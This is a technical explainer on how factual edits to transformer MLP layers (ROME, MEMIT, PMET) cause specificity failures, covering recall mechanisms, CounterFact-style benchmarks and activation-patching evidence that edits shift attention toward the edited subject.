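# Attention drift as a cause of specificity failures after factual edits to MLP layers

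## How does a language model recall a fact, and how does an MLP edit change it?

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. During training, a model learns from its text that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) come to hold that fact in some form. To make the model answer "New York" instead, an editor alters a small share of those weights and hopes that nothing else changes. The example uses a false answer because hardly any training text places the tower in New York, so if the model starts to answer that way, the edit is the cause.

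Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, use this edit to illustrate a side effect: the new answer also appears in response to other prompts that mention the tower. They attribute much of this problem to attention, the part of the model that moves information between words. The edit doesn't change the attention layers' weights, so explaining how it could affect attention requires knowing how a model recalls a fact and where in that process the edit acts.

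The methods at issue are called locate-then-edit methods. They pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and then rewrite weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the template for the others. ROME treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. If it changes Paris to New York, the Eiffel Tower is the edited subject and New York is the new object. The true object is the correct answer to whichever prompt is being tested.

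### Inside the transformer

A language model cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 of them. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model on which much editing research runs, has 28. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector:

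$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the token with the highest probability should be "Paris".

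The MLP processes each token separately. Only attention carries information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Tower" can therefore depend on "The Eiffel" but not on "is located in".

Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head does two separable things. Take a head at the final token, "in". From that token's vector $x_i$ the head computes a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. From the vector of each token up to and including the final one it computes a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$. It compares the query with every key and turns the results into attention weights:

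$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to "Tower" must give less to the rest of the prompt.

The weights settle only how much each token counts. What the head carries over from a token is a different matter, and it depends on the values, $x_j W_V$, which a further matrix $W_O$ maps back into the residual stream. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the head adds

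$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to the final token's vector. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) puts the division plainly: queries and keys decide where a head reads, values and the output matrix decide what it moves. The same work points out that anyone can plot the first half and inspect it, while the second half is a dense vector with no obvious meaning. That may be part of why attention weights get so much of the attention from researchers.

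Suppose an attention head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.2, and the content it carries from there would raise the score of "New York" by 5 points at full weight. The head's attention contribution to that answer, meaning what it adds to the answer's score, is then 1 point. If a change to the model raises the contribution to 2 points, the weight may have risen to 0.4 with the same content, or the content may have become twice as strong at the same weight. The contribution alone does not show which happened. A high weight alone doesn't prove much either, since a head can attend heavily to a token whose content favours no particular answer. Because the key and the value both come from the same vector $x_j$, an edit that changes the vector at "Tower" can change both the weight and the content at once.

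### Recall in three steps

The attention diagnosis relies on the account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. According to this account, early MLP layers first add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final token. Last, attention heads in the later layers use the relation to extract the attribute that the prompt asks for. In the running example, the vector at "Tower" comes to encode Paris, France, iron and many other attributes, the vector at "in" comes to represent a request for a location, and heads at "in" extract "Paris" from the vector at "Tower".

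Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout to find the order in which information reaches the final token. They blocked that token from attending to chosen positions over a window of neighbouring layers and measured the change in the answer's probability. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

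The evidence for enrichment is less direct. Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector at each layer into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, as if that layer were the last, and measured what share of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The share rose to nearly 50% at the subject's last token, well above its level at other positions. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the effect of removing the MLPs is too large for that alone to explain.

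For extraction, they looked at what each attention layer added to the final token. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output ranked the eventual answer first when converted to vocabulary scores, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. At the moment of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, but the attention output ranked it first, so the heads do more than pass along a finished answer. In nearly a third of prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first, so the three steps describe the usual route but not the only one.

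Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four newer models on facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club. Swapping the relation in a prompt moved the final token's attention to the subject to different heads, far more than swapping only the year did. Removing the information that these relation-sensitive heads carried from the subject made the answers worse. This fits the third step and suggests that, in an unedited model, the question determines which heads draw information from the subject.

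The evidence for the first step is weaker outside the GPT family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT models and found a similar pattern in Llama, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. Corrupting those attention layers had little effect in one test, which seemed to contradict the Qwen result. They concluded that the test had not suppressed attention enough, and a stricter version that set the layers' output to zero supported the original finding.

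Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to give the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the required processing usually ended early, on average at about layer 5 and layer 8 respectively, in line with the 2023 account. But it took several layers, often with gaps between them, and for roughly four facts in five they found a second set of layers that also sufficed. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that an edit may succeed because it intervenes at a stage the computation has to pass through, wherever the knowledge is stored.

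This weakens Wang and colleagues' use of the account only slightly, if at all. They rely more on the third step than the first, and they ran their main diagnostic experiments on GPT-J, one of the two models in which Geva and colleagues developed the account. Extending the diagnosis to Qwen-like models has less support.

### What ROME changes

To decide where ROME should edit a model, Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its value from the first run, then measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs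 at that token, over several layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to edit a middle MLP layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, at the subject's last token.

ROME treats the MLP as a memory. The first of the MLP's two matrices, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a pattern of activations $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the MLP's output, $v = Wk$. One can think of $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $v$ as the stored information about it. These keys and values are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. Storing a new fact requires a key for the Eiffel Tower, a value that produces "New York", and a change to $W$ that maps the key to the value.

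**The key.** The pattern at "Tower" varies somewhat with the text before it. Meng and colleagues therefore put short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$, recorded the pattern at the subject's last token each time, and took the average:

$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Without the random texts, their overall benchmark score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

**The target vector.** ROME next looks for the MLP output $v^*$ that makes the model give the new object. It puts a trial vector $z$ in place of the MLP's output at "Tower", lets the rest of the model run as usual, and improves $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps. No weights change at this stage. The quantity to minimise is

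$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \;+\; \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

where $P_z$ stands for the model's probabilities with $z$ in place and $P$ for those of the untouched model. The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$, New York, a high probability after the prompt $p$, "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The second term concerns another prompt, $p'$, of the form "Eiffel Tower is a", and $\omega$ sets how much it counts.

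That second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$, weighted by the probability under $P$. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows when outcomes that are likely under $P$ are rare under $Q$. It is not symmetric, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. In ROME, it penalises a $z$ that would change how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", because the edit should change the tower's location to New York but leave the model still describing it as a tower.

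This term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, but it doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The term, after all, covers only one sentence pattern. Nothing in the objective protects the tower's colour, height or architect, or refers to attention weights.

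**The update.** It remains to write the pair into $W$. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k^* = v^*$ exactly and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. Stack the existing keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and let $C = KK^{T}$. The problem then has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{T}k^*}$$

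Nobody can list the keys that a model acquired in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key patterns on Wikipedia text. The estimate may differ from $C$ by a constant factor, but that factor cancels out of the update. The update is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. The whole edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

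Multiplying the new matrix by an arbitrary key $k$ shows what the edit does to everything else:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*)$$

The fraction equals 1 when $k = k^*$, so the MLP outputs the full target vector. It is close to 0 for keys that have little in common with $k^*$, and the MLP then behaves as before. The effect of the edit therefore depends on the subject of the prompt but hardly on the relation. For example, the key at "Tower" is identical in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", because later words cannot influence an earlier token. So the MLP outputs practically the same target vector for both prompts, and gradient descent shaped that vector to produce "New York".

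In the three-step account, ROME changes the output of step one but not the mechanisms behind steps two and three. Whether the model then answers "New York" or the name of the architect depends on how the later layers, including their attention heads, process a vector that did not occur in training.

Two descendants of ROME, MEMIT and PMET, recur in this research. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares compromise between old and new facts, and spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) optimises the attention output and the MLP output together at the subject's last token. It writes only the MLP part into the weights, on the view that attention holds general patterns for extracting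 knowledge and needs no update.

### Measuring an edit

After a good edit, the model gives the new object in response to the prompt used for the edit (edit success) and to rewordings of that prompt (generalisation), while its other facts and behaviour stay the same (specificity).

The standard test is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled along with ROME. Each record comes with the requested edit, two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts. The last of these ask the same question about other subjects for which the original object is correct. For the Eiffel Tower edit they might ask where the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées is, and the answer should still be Paris. Meng and colleagues chose such close relatives on purpose, since an edit is likelier to spill over onto subjects that resemble the edited one. Three scores follow, each the percentage of cases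 in which an inequality holds:

- Efficacy Score (ES), for edit success: $P(\text{new object}) > P(\text{true object})$ on the edited prompt, where "true object" means the original answer, Paris.
- Paraphrase Score (PS), for generalisation: the same inequality on a reworded prompt, such as "The Tower of Eiffel stands in".
- Neighbourhood Score (NS), for specificity: $P(\text{true object}) > P(\text{new object})$ on a prompt about a neighbouring subject.

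Wang and colleagues edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a similar dataset, and obtained the following scores.

| | ES | PS | NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20.86 | 17.70 | 82.43 |
| ROME | 99.88 | 99.58 | 79.45 |
| MEMIT | 99.94 | 99.52 | 82.52 |
| PMET | 99.40 | 92.67 | 81.49 |

The top row shows that unedited GPT-J already preferred the false object on about a fifth of the prompts, so the realistic ceiling for NS is around 82, not 100. ROME falls three points below that ceiling, PMET falls one point below it, and MEMIT matches it. Damage from an edit can lower NS sharply. When Meng and colleagues changed facts in GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer, ES reached 100 but NS dropped to 10.3, meaning the model also preferred the new answer for almost every neighbour.

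High scores on these metrics can hide failures of locate-then-edit methods. Each score only compares two probabilities, so an answer can pass even when a third, wrong answer is more probable than both. The choice of prompts matters more. A neighbourhood prompt for the Eiffel Tower edit names the Louvre, not the tower, so it barely activates the key used in the edit. A model can therefore match the best NS in the table even if "New York" wrongly appears in its answers to all other questions about the tower.

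## What goes wrong when a prompt mentions the edited subject?

Meng and colleagues concluded that ROME edits both generalise and stay specific, whereas earlier methods sacrificed one for the other. But their specificity scores came entirely from neighbourhood prompts, which hardly activate the edited key. Such prompts can't show what the later layers do with the target vector when a question mentions the edited subject but is about something else.

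CounterFact does contain suitable prompts. One record, which changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, includes the prompt "Danielle Darrieux was born in". But this prompt belongs to a group meant for judging longer generated text and doesn't count towards the Neighbourhood Score.

Thibodeau's *But is it really in Rome?* (2022) reported early, informal experiments, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote as if the tower stood there when the prompt named it, but wrote about the Colosseum when the prompt started from Rome and left the name out. When the prompt named the tower, the model also mentioned Rome much more often than it had mentioned Paris before the edit. The Darrieux edit similarly depended on the name, and the model still gave her mother tongue as French when the prompt identified her only through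 a film. Thibodeau suspected that ROME promotes the new object too strongly, but the pattern was less clear with other cities.

### Loud facts

The same post passed on an example from a hackathon project. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The people behind the project then studied the problem systematically in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023). They used ROME to make the Louvre edit in GPT-2-medium, a 355-million-parameter model, and describe two side effects. Mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". They call such associations "loud facts".

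CounterFact would miss both. Its prompts don't mention the Louvre, and its score is based only on the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome", so it doesn't reflect a jump in the probability of "Vatican". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues changed both the prompts and the metric to fix these problems.

The new prompts make up a benchmark called CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French. The tests covered three models, edited one fact at a time with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which retrains a single layer but limits how much any weight can change. The Neighbourhood Scores for GPT-J, given here as fractions instead of percentages, were as follows.

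| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The score of unedited GPT-J, in the top row, falls by 0.20 when a false sentence about Darrieux precedes the question. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest this is due to recency bias, the tendency of language models to repeat answers that appeared shortly before. The prompt contains the word "English", and a model may repeat it regardless of what its weights store about Darrieux. Part of the edited models' drop is therefore the ordinary influence of the preceding text. Subtracting 0.20 leaves a further drop of 0.26 for ROME, 0.22 for MEMIT and 0.05 for constrained fine-tuning. This separation is rough, since an edit might also strengthen the model's ordinary response to the text instead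 of adding a separate effect.

Fine-tuning goes from joint last among the editing methods to first, but that doesn't make it the better method. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out that it copes less well with paraphrases. A weaker edit probably also interferes less with other facts.

The smaller models did worse. ROME's score fell from 0.76 on CounterFact to 0.14 on CounterFact+ in GPT-2 XL, and from 0.72 to 0.11 in GPT-2-medium. The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+ at smaller sizes, scoring 0.52 for GPT-2 XL and 0.46 for GPT-2-medium. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues leave open whether the problem would disappear in very large models.

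### Measuring the change across all answers

The new metric is the Neighborhood KL divergence, or NKL. It compares the unedited model's probabilities $P$ for the next token with the edited model's probabilities $P^*$, over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{W}$:

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The score is the average over all neighbourhood prompts, and lower is better. The formula doesn't single out the true object or the new object, so a change in the probability of "Vatican" counts too. NKL also helps with recency bias, because both models receive the same prompt, starting with the sentence about Darrieux, and $P$ already includes any effect that sentence has on the unedited model.

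On GPT-J, NKL was about 5 times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME and about 11 times as high for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as high for constrained fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the Neighbourhood Score that the edits themselves cause much of the failure.

The absolute values are hard to interpret. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give 0.000018 for ROME on CounterFact+, which is too small to be the sum in the formula because a divergence that small is incompatible with the probability shifts they measured on the same prompts. The size would be about right if their code averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing. Averaging would not change ratios between values for the same model.

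Later work supports the case against scores that compare only two answers, which are a poor measure of how much an edit has changed the model's other answers. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once in Llama 3 8B and tested it on ordinary neighbourhood prompts, with no edited statement in front. The two-answer score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the most probable next token changed on nearly a quarter of the prompts. Not every such change is an error, as a different first word can begin an equally good answer. Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the term that protects existing knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The two-answer score stayed within a band of 2.6 points, while the KL divergence went from 0.015 to 0.552.

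### The Relation and Distract Neighborhood tasks

CounterFact+ prompts mention the edited subject and then test a fact about a different one. A simpler case is a question about the edited subject itself, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues called the danger in this case essence drift but did not explicitly test for it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted this in *Editing Large Language Models* and built such a test.

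Wang and colleagues test both cases. Let $s$ be the edited subject, $r$ the relation that the edit changes, and $o_{\text{edit}}$ the new object. The Relation task keeps the subject and asks for another attribute $r'$ that the edit should not affect. The edited model passes if

$$P(o_{\text{true}} \mid s, r') > P(o_{\text{edit}} \mid s, r')$$

For the prompt "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the true colour must be more probable than "New York". According to Wang and colleagues, edited models tend to give the new object instead, producing sentences like "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York".

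The Distract Neighborhood task is the CounterFact+ test under another name. It puts the edited sentence before a question about a neighbouring subject $s'$, and the model passes if

$$P(o_{\text{true}} \mid (s, r, o_{\text{edit}}) \oplus (s', r)) > P(o_{\text{edit}} \mid (s, r, o_{\text{edit}}) \oplus (s', r))$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. An example is "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in", after which "Paris" must be more probable than "New York". The Relation Score (RS) and the Distract Neighborhood Score (DNS) are the percentages of prompts that a model passes.

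A Distract Neighborhood prompt contains the new object, so a model can answer wrongly by copying it from the text. That can't happen in a Relation prompt, which doesn't mention "New York". If the edited model prefers "New York" there and the unedited model did not, the preference must come from the edit.

Other benchmarks have similar tests. RippleEdits includes one called Relation Specificity. According to *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), it checks that an edit to the sibling of the musician Prince leaves unrelated facts about Prince unchanged. The more recent EVOKE benchmark has counterparts of both tasks. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) still follows the older practice, changing where Tim Cook works and then measuring specificity by asking where Kevan Parekh works.

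Neither CounterFact nor related datasets had all the prompts that Wang and colleagues needed, so they combined two datasets in equal parts, for a total of 1,683 facts. CounterFact supplied paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts. WikiData-counterfact, a set of false facts about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, supplied questions about other attributes.

Some questions about other attributes are unfair tests of specificity, because a sensible edit should change their answers. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen instead of a German one, a model might reasonably infer that he was born in Canada, but his gender should stay the same. Wang and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4 each edit together with each test prompt, asked whether the two were related, and used the answers to filter the prompts. The filter depends on GPT-4's judgement, but GPT-4 would have to be wrong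 very often to account for differences as large as the ones they found.

### How large the failure is

The table gives the scores for the three models in their main comparison, after single edits.

| | GPT-J, RS | GPT-J, DNS | Llama 3 8B, RS | Llama 3 8B, DNS | GPT-NeoX 20B, RS | GPT-NeoX 20B, DNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.73 | 61.99 | 92.66 | 64.25 | 83.76 | 58.34 |
| ROME | 11.94 | 30.42 | 29.38 | 52.21 | 15.11 | 8.84 |
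| MEMIT | 25.78 | 38.00 | 17.44 | 30.55 | 35.24 | 16.22 |
| PMET | 27.68 | 39.79 | 19.84 | 32.12 | 12.29 | 7.41 |

Wang and colleagues report two different sets of MEMIT scores for GPT-J. One is identical to the MEMIT scores for Llama 3, which suggests a copying error, so the table uses the other. In the set used here, MEMIT's ordinary Neighbourhood Score on GPT-J is 81.42, a point below the unedited model's score. The rejected set gives 82.52, which is level with the unedited model.

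In all fifteen combinations of model and method that Wang and colleagues tested, including those with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 13B, the Relation Score fell to less than half of the unedited model's. On GPT-J, ROME lowered the Relation Score by 68 points and the score on the ordinary neighbourhood test by two or three.

The Distract Neighborhood Score is less uniform across models. GPT-J scores 62 before editing and 30 after a ROME edit, close to the 0.63 and 0.33 on CounterFact+, so two groups using different samples of facts found effects of similar size. But ROME lowers the score by only 12 points for Llama 3 and 7 for Llama 2 13B, compared with almost 50 for GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX is the largest of the five models, which is evidence against the idea that the problem fades as models grow. After a ROME edit, a Llama model can fail badly on questions about the edited subject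 and still do fairly well when the subject appears only in the preceding sentence. Any explanation of specificity failure has to be consistent with that difference.

The pattern mostly holds on other data. On all of CounterFact, ROME lowered GPT-J's DNS from 62.74 to 29.44. On another 2,532 records, which include question-and-answer pairs and recent facts from Wikipedia, RS fell from 68.19 to 18.81. DNS fell only slightly there, from 35.42 to 31.83, but the unedited model already failed most of those prompts.

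Methods outside the locate-then-edit family do no better. Wang and colleagues tried two on GPT-J. WISE keeps its edits in a side memory and scored 25.24 on the Relation task and 5.87 on Distract Neighborhood. MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes and scored 24.46 and 5.40. MEND also dropped to 11.80 on the ordinary neighbourhood test, so its damage extends well beyond prompts that mention the edited subject.

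Yao and colleagues had found much less damage on questions about the subject's other attributes. On 804 CounterFact records with GPT-J, ROME scored 78.94 and MEMIT 86.78, and they concluded that the better methods change only the targeted attribute. Their Distract Neighborhood results were closer to those of other groups, with ROME scoring 50.35, compared with 93.61 on ordinary neighbours.

The disagreement may come from how Yao and colleagues scored the answers. They counted how often the edited model's prediction matched the unedited model's, and did not compare the true object with the new one. If such a count is made token by token, with the earlier tokens of the answer supplied each time, it can make an edited model look better than it is. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that has just read "Massachusetts" and continues with "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question.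 Yao and colleagues also used full questions as prompts, such as which country Grant Hill represents in sport. These resemble the unfinished sentences used for editing less than the Relation prompts do. Without a test that applies both scores to the same prompts, it's hard to say which difference matters more.

### What the scores count

A Relation Score of 11.94 means that the new object was at least as probable as the true object on about 88% of the prompts. The model may have answered with the new object less often than that, since a third answer could have been more probable than both. Wang and colleagues write that the edited model incorrectly outputs the new object in over half of the test cases, but a comparison of two probabilities cannot establish this.

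The average probabilities give a better idea of what the model would write. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on Relation prompts, and the true object 3.3%. On Distract Neighborhood prompts, the figures were 24.9% and 10.5%. So the model would often answer Relation prompts with the new object. This is less certain for Distract Neighborhood prompts. The model fails the comparison on about 70% of them, but with an average of 24.9%, the new object can have more than half of the probability on at most half of them.

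The unedited model was not confident either, giving the true object an average probability of only 8.8% on Relation prompts and 13.8% on Distract Neighborhood prompts. In most cases, therefore, the edit introduced a strong new candidate where the model had spread its probability over many continuations, rather than replacing firm knowledge. Because probabilities add up to 1, the rise of the new object would by itself push the true object down from 8.8% to about 4.6% if all other answers shrank in proportion. This would account for most of the observed fall to 3.3%, though a calculation from averages is rough.

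Wang and colleagues print three continuations of Distract Neighborhood prompts. After an edit that made a musician perform poetry, the ROME-edited model wrote that the next musician played the piano, so the edit did not leak. After an edit that gave a television show a French origin, the continuation about a different subject repeatedly mentioned France or the French. In the third example, the edit had made a footballer a goaltender, and when the prompt mentioned him before asking about another player, the continuation made that player a goaltender too. But the unedited GPT-J, given the same opening sentences, also wrote about French writers in the second case and a goalkeeper in the third. Three examples prove little, but like the drop in the unedited model's scores, they suggest that some apparent leakage is a response to the text of the prompt.

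A stricter test would check the generated text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* counts an edit as successful only if the output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new object and not the old one. A specificity test could use the same rule with the two objects swapped.

### Questions unrelated to the edit

In both tasks, the new object is a possible kind of answer to some of the questions. Wang and colleagues also tested questions unrelated to the edit, using PIQA, a set of commonsense questions about the physical world. Each question has two answer options, so guessing yields about 50%. They measured accuracy on the questions alone and with the edited sentence in front.

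In most settings, the edits barely changed accuracy on prompts that mentioned the edited subject. Unedited GPT-J scored 74.08 with the sentence in front, and 74.37 after a ROME edit. Across the four models other than GPT-NeoX, no editing method lowered accuracy by more than about 1.2 points compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. GPT-NeoX's accuracy with the sentence in front fell further, from 76.46 to 72.77 after ROME edits and to 64.72 after PMET edits. Without the sentence, the PMET version scored 77.06, only about a point below the unedited model. So the PMET edits left the model's common sense largely intact, and the damage showed up when the prompt mentioned the edited subject.

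Yao and colleagues found a different kind of damage with the same questions. They made 100 consecutive edits to GPT-J, then ran PIQA without including any edited sentence in the prompts. The model scored 52.12 after ROME's edits, hardly better than guessing, and 74.62 after MEMIT's. The accumulated weight changes hurt the model even on prompts that mentioned none of the edited subjects. Specificity failure, as Wang and colleagues define it, can occur after a single edit, but only when the prompt names the edited subject.

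## What evidence traces the failure to attention?

ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, but the model answers from the final token, so the damage has to travel between them through attention. The later heads might give "Tower" the same weight as before and carry over whatever the edit put there. Or they might carry it over and also give "Tower" more weight, at the expense of the rest of the prompt. Only the second case is attention drift, so Wang and colleagues need evidence that the weight on "Tower" increases.

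Their diagnostic experiments all use ROME on GPT-J, with the edit in layer 5 of 28.

### Copying activations out of the edited model

Wang and colleagues call their first experiment contaminating substitution. They ran the edited model on a test prompt and stored the outputs of its attention layers and MLPs at each token. They then ran the original model on the same prompt but overwrote some of its outputs with the stored ones. Each time they replaced one type of module, at one token, over a window of neighbouring layers. The effect is the change in the true object's probability:

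$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{patched}}(o_{\text{true}} \mid \text{prompt}) - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{true}} \mid \text{prompt})$$

A strongly negative value marks a place where the edited model's activations are enough to spoil the original model's answer.

This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run into another and watch the output. The two runs usually use one model with different prompts, but here the models differ and the prompt stays the same. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) describes an earlier use of this design, in which copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B into the original raised the original's performance to match theirs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching detects only what differs between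 the two runs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the edit is the only difference, so any effect must come from it.

On the Distract Neighborhood task, with windows of six layers, the MLP outputs lowered the true object's probability by up to 4.59 percentage points and the attention outputs by up to 3.74, compared with 5.26 for the whole edit. The MLP outputs had a large effect near the edited layer, as expected. The attention outputs had a large effect in the middle and upper layers, at the final token.

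The 5.26-point drop is larger than the average drop of 3.36 points on the same task in Wang and colleagues' main results. They may have used a different selection of prompts here, so the three figures from this experiment are best compared with one another.

The MLP and attention effects can't be added together, though. They sum to 8.33 points, more than the edit's entire effect, because the two kinds of module lie one after the other on the same route. If the original model receives the altered MLP outputs at "Tower", its own attention heads carry the damage to the final token. If it receives the altered attention outputs at the final token, the same damage arrives there directly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this mediation. A later component has already taken in the effects of the earlier ones, so patching it alone can reproduce them. For the same reason, 3.74 out of 5.26 doesn't mean that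 attention causes 71% of the failure and something else causes the remaining 29%.

Even effects on separate routes would not simply add up when measured as probabilities. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component adds 2 points to an answer's score, which may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

The size of the restored window also affects the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the MLP outputs of several GPT-2 XL layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum. They advise reading such a result as the joint effect of the whole window. Wang and colleagues found the damage in similar regions when they tried other window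 sizes, with larger drops for larger windows, so the location seems fairly robust. But the 3.74 points measure the joint effect of six attention layers and are little evidence about any one of them.

The map for the Relation task looks similar. In both tasks, copying activations lowers the probability of the true object in largely the same places where it raises the probability of the new object. Wang and colleagues suggest that one flow of information drives both changes. Some of this overlap is automatic, because a large gain in one answer's probability must reduce the total probability of the others.

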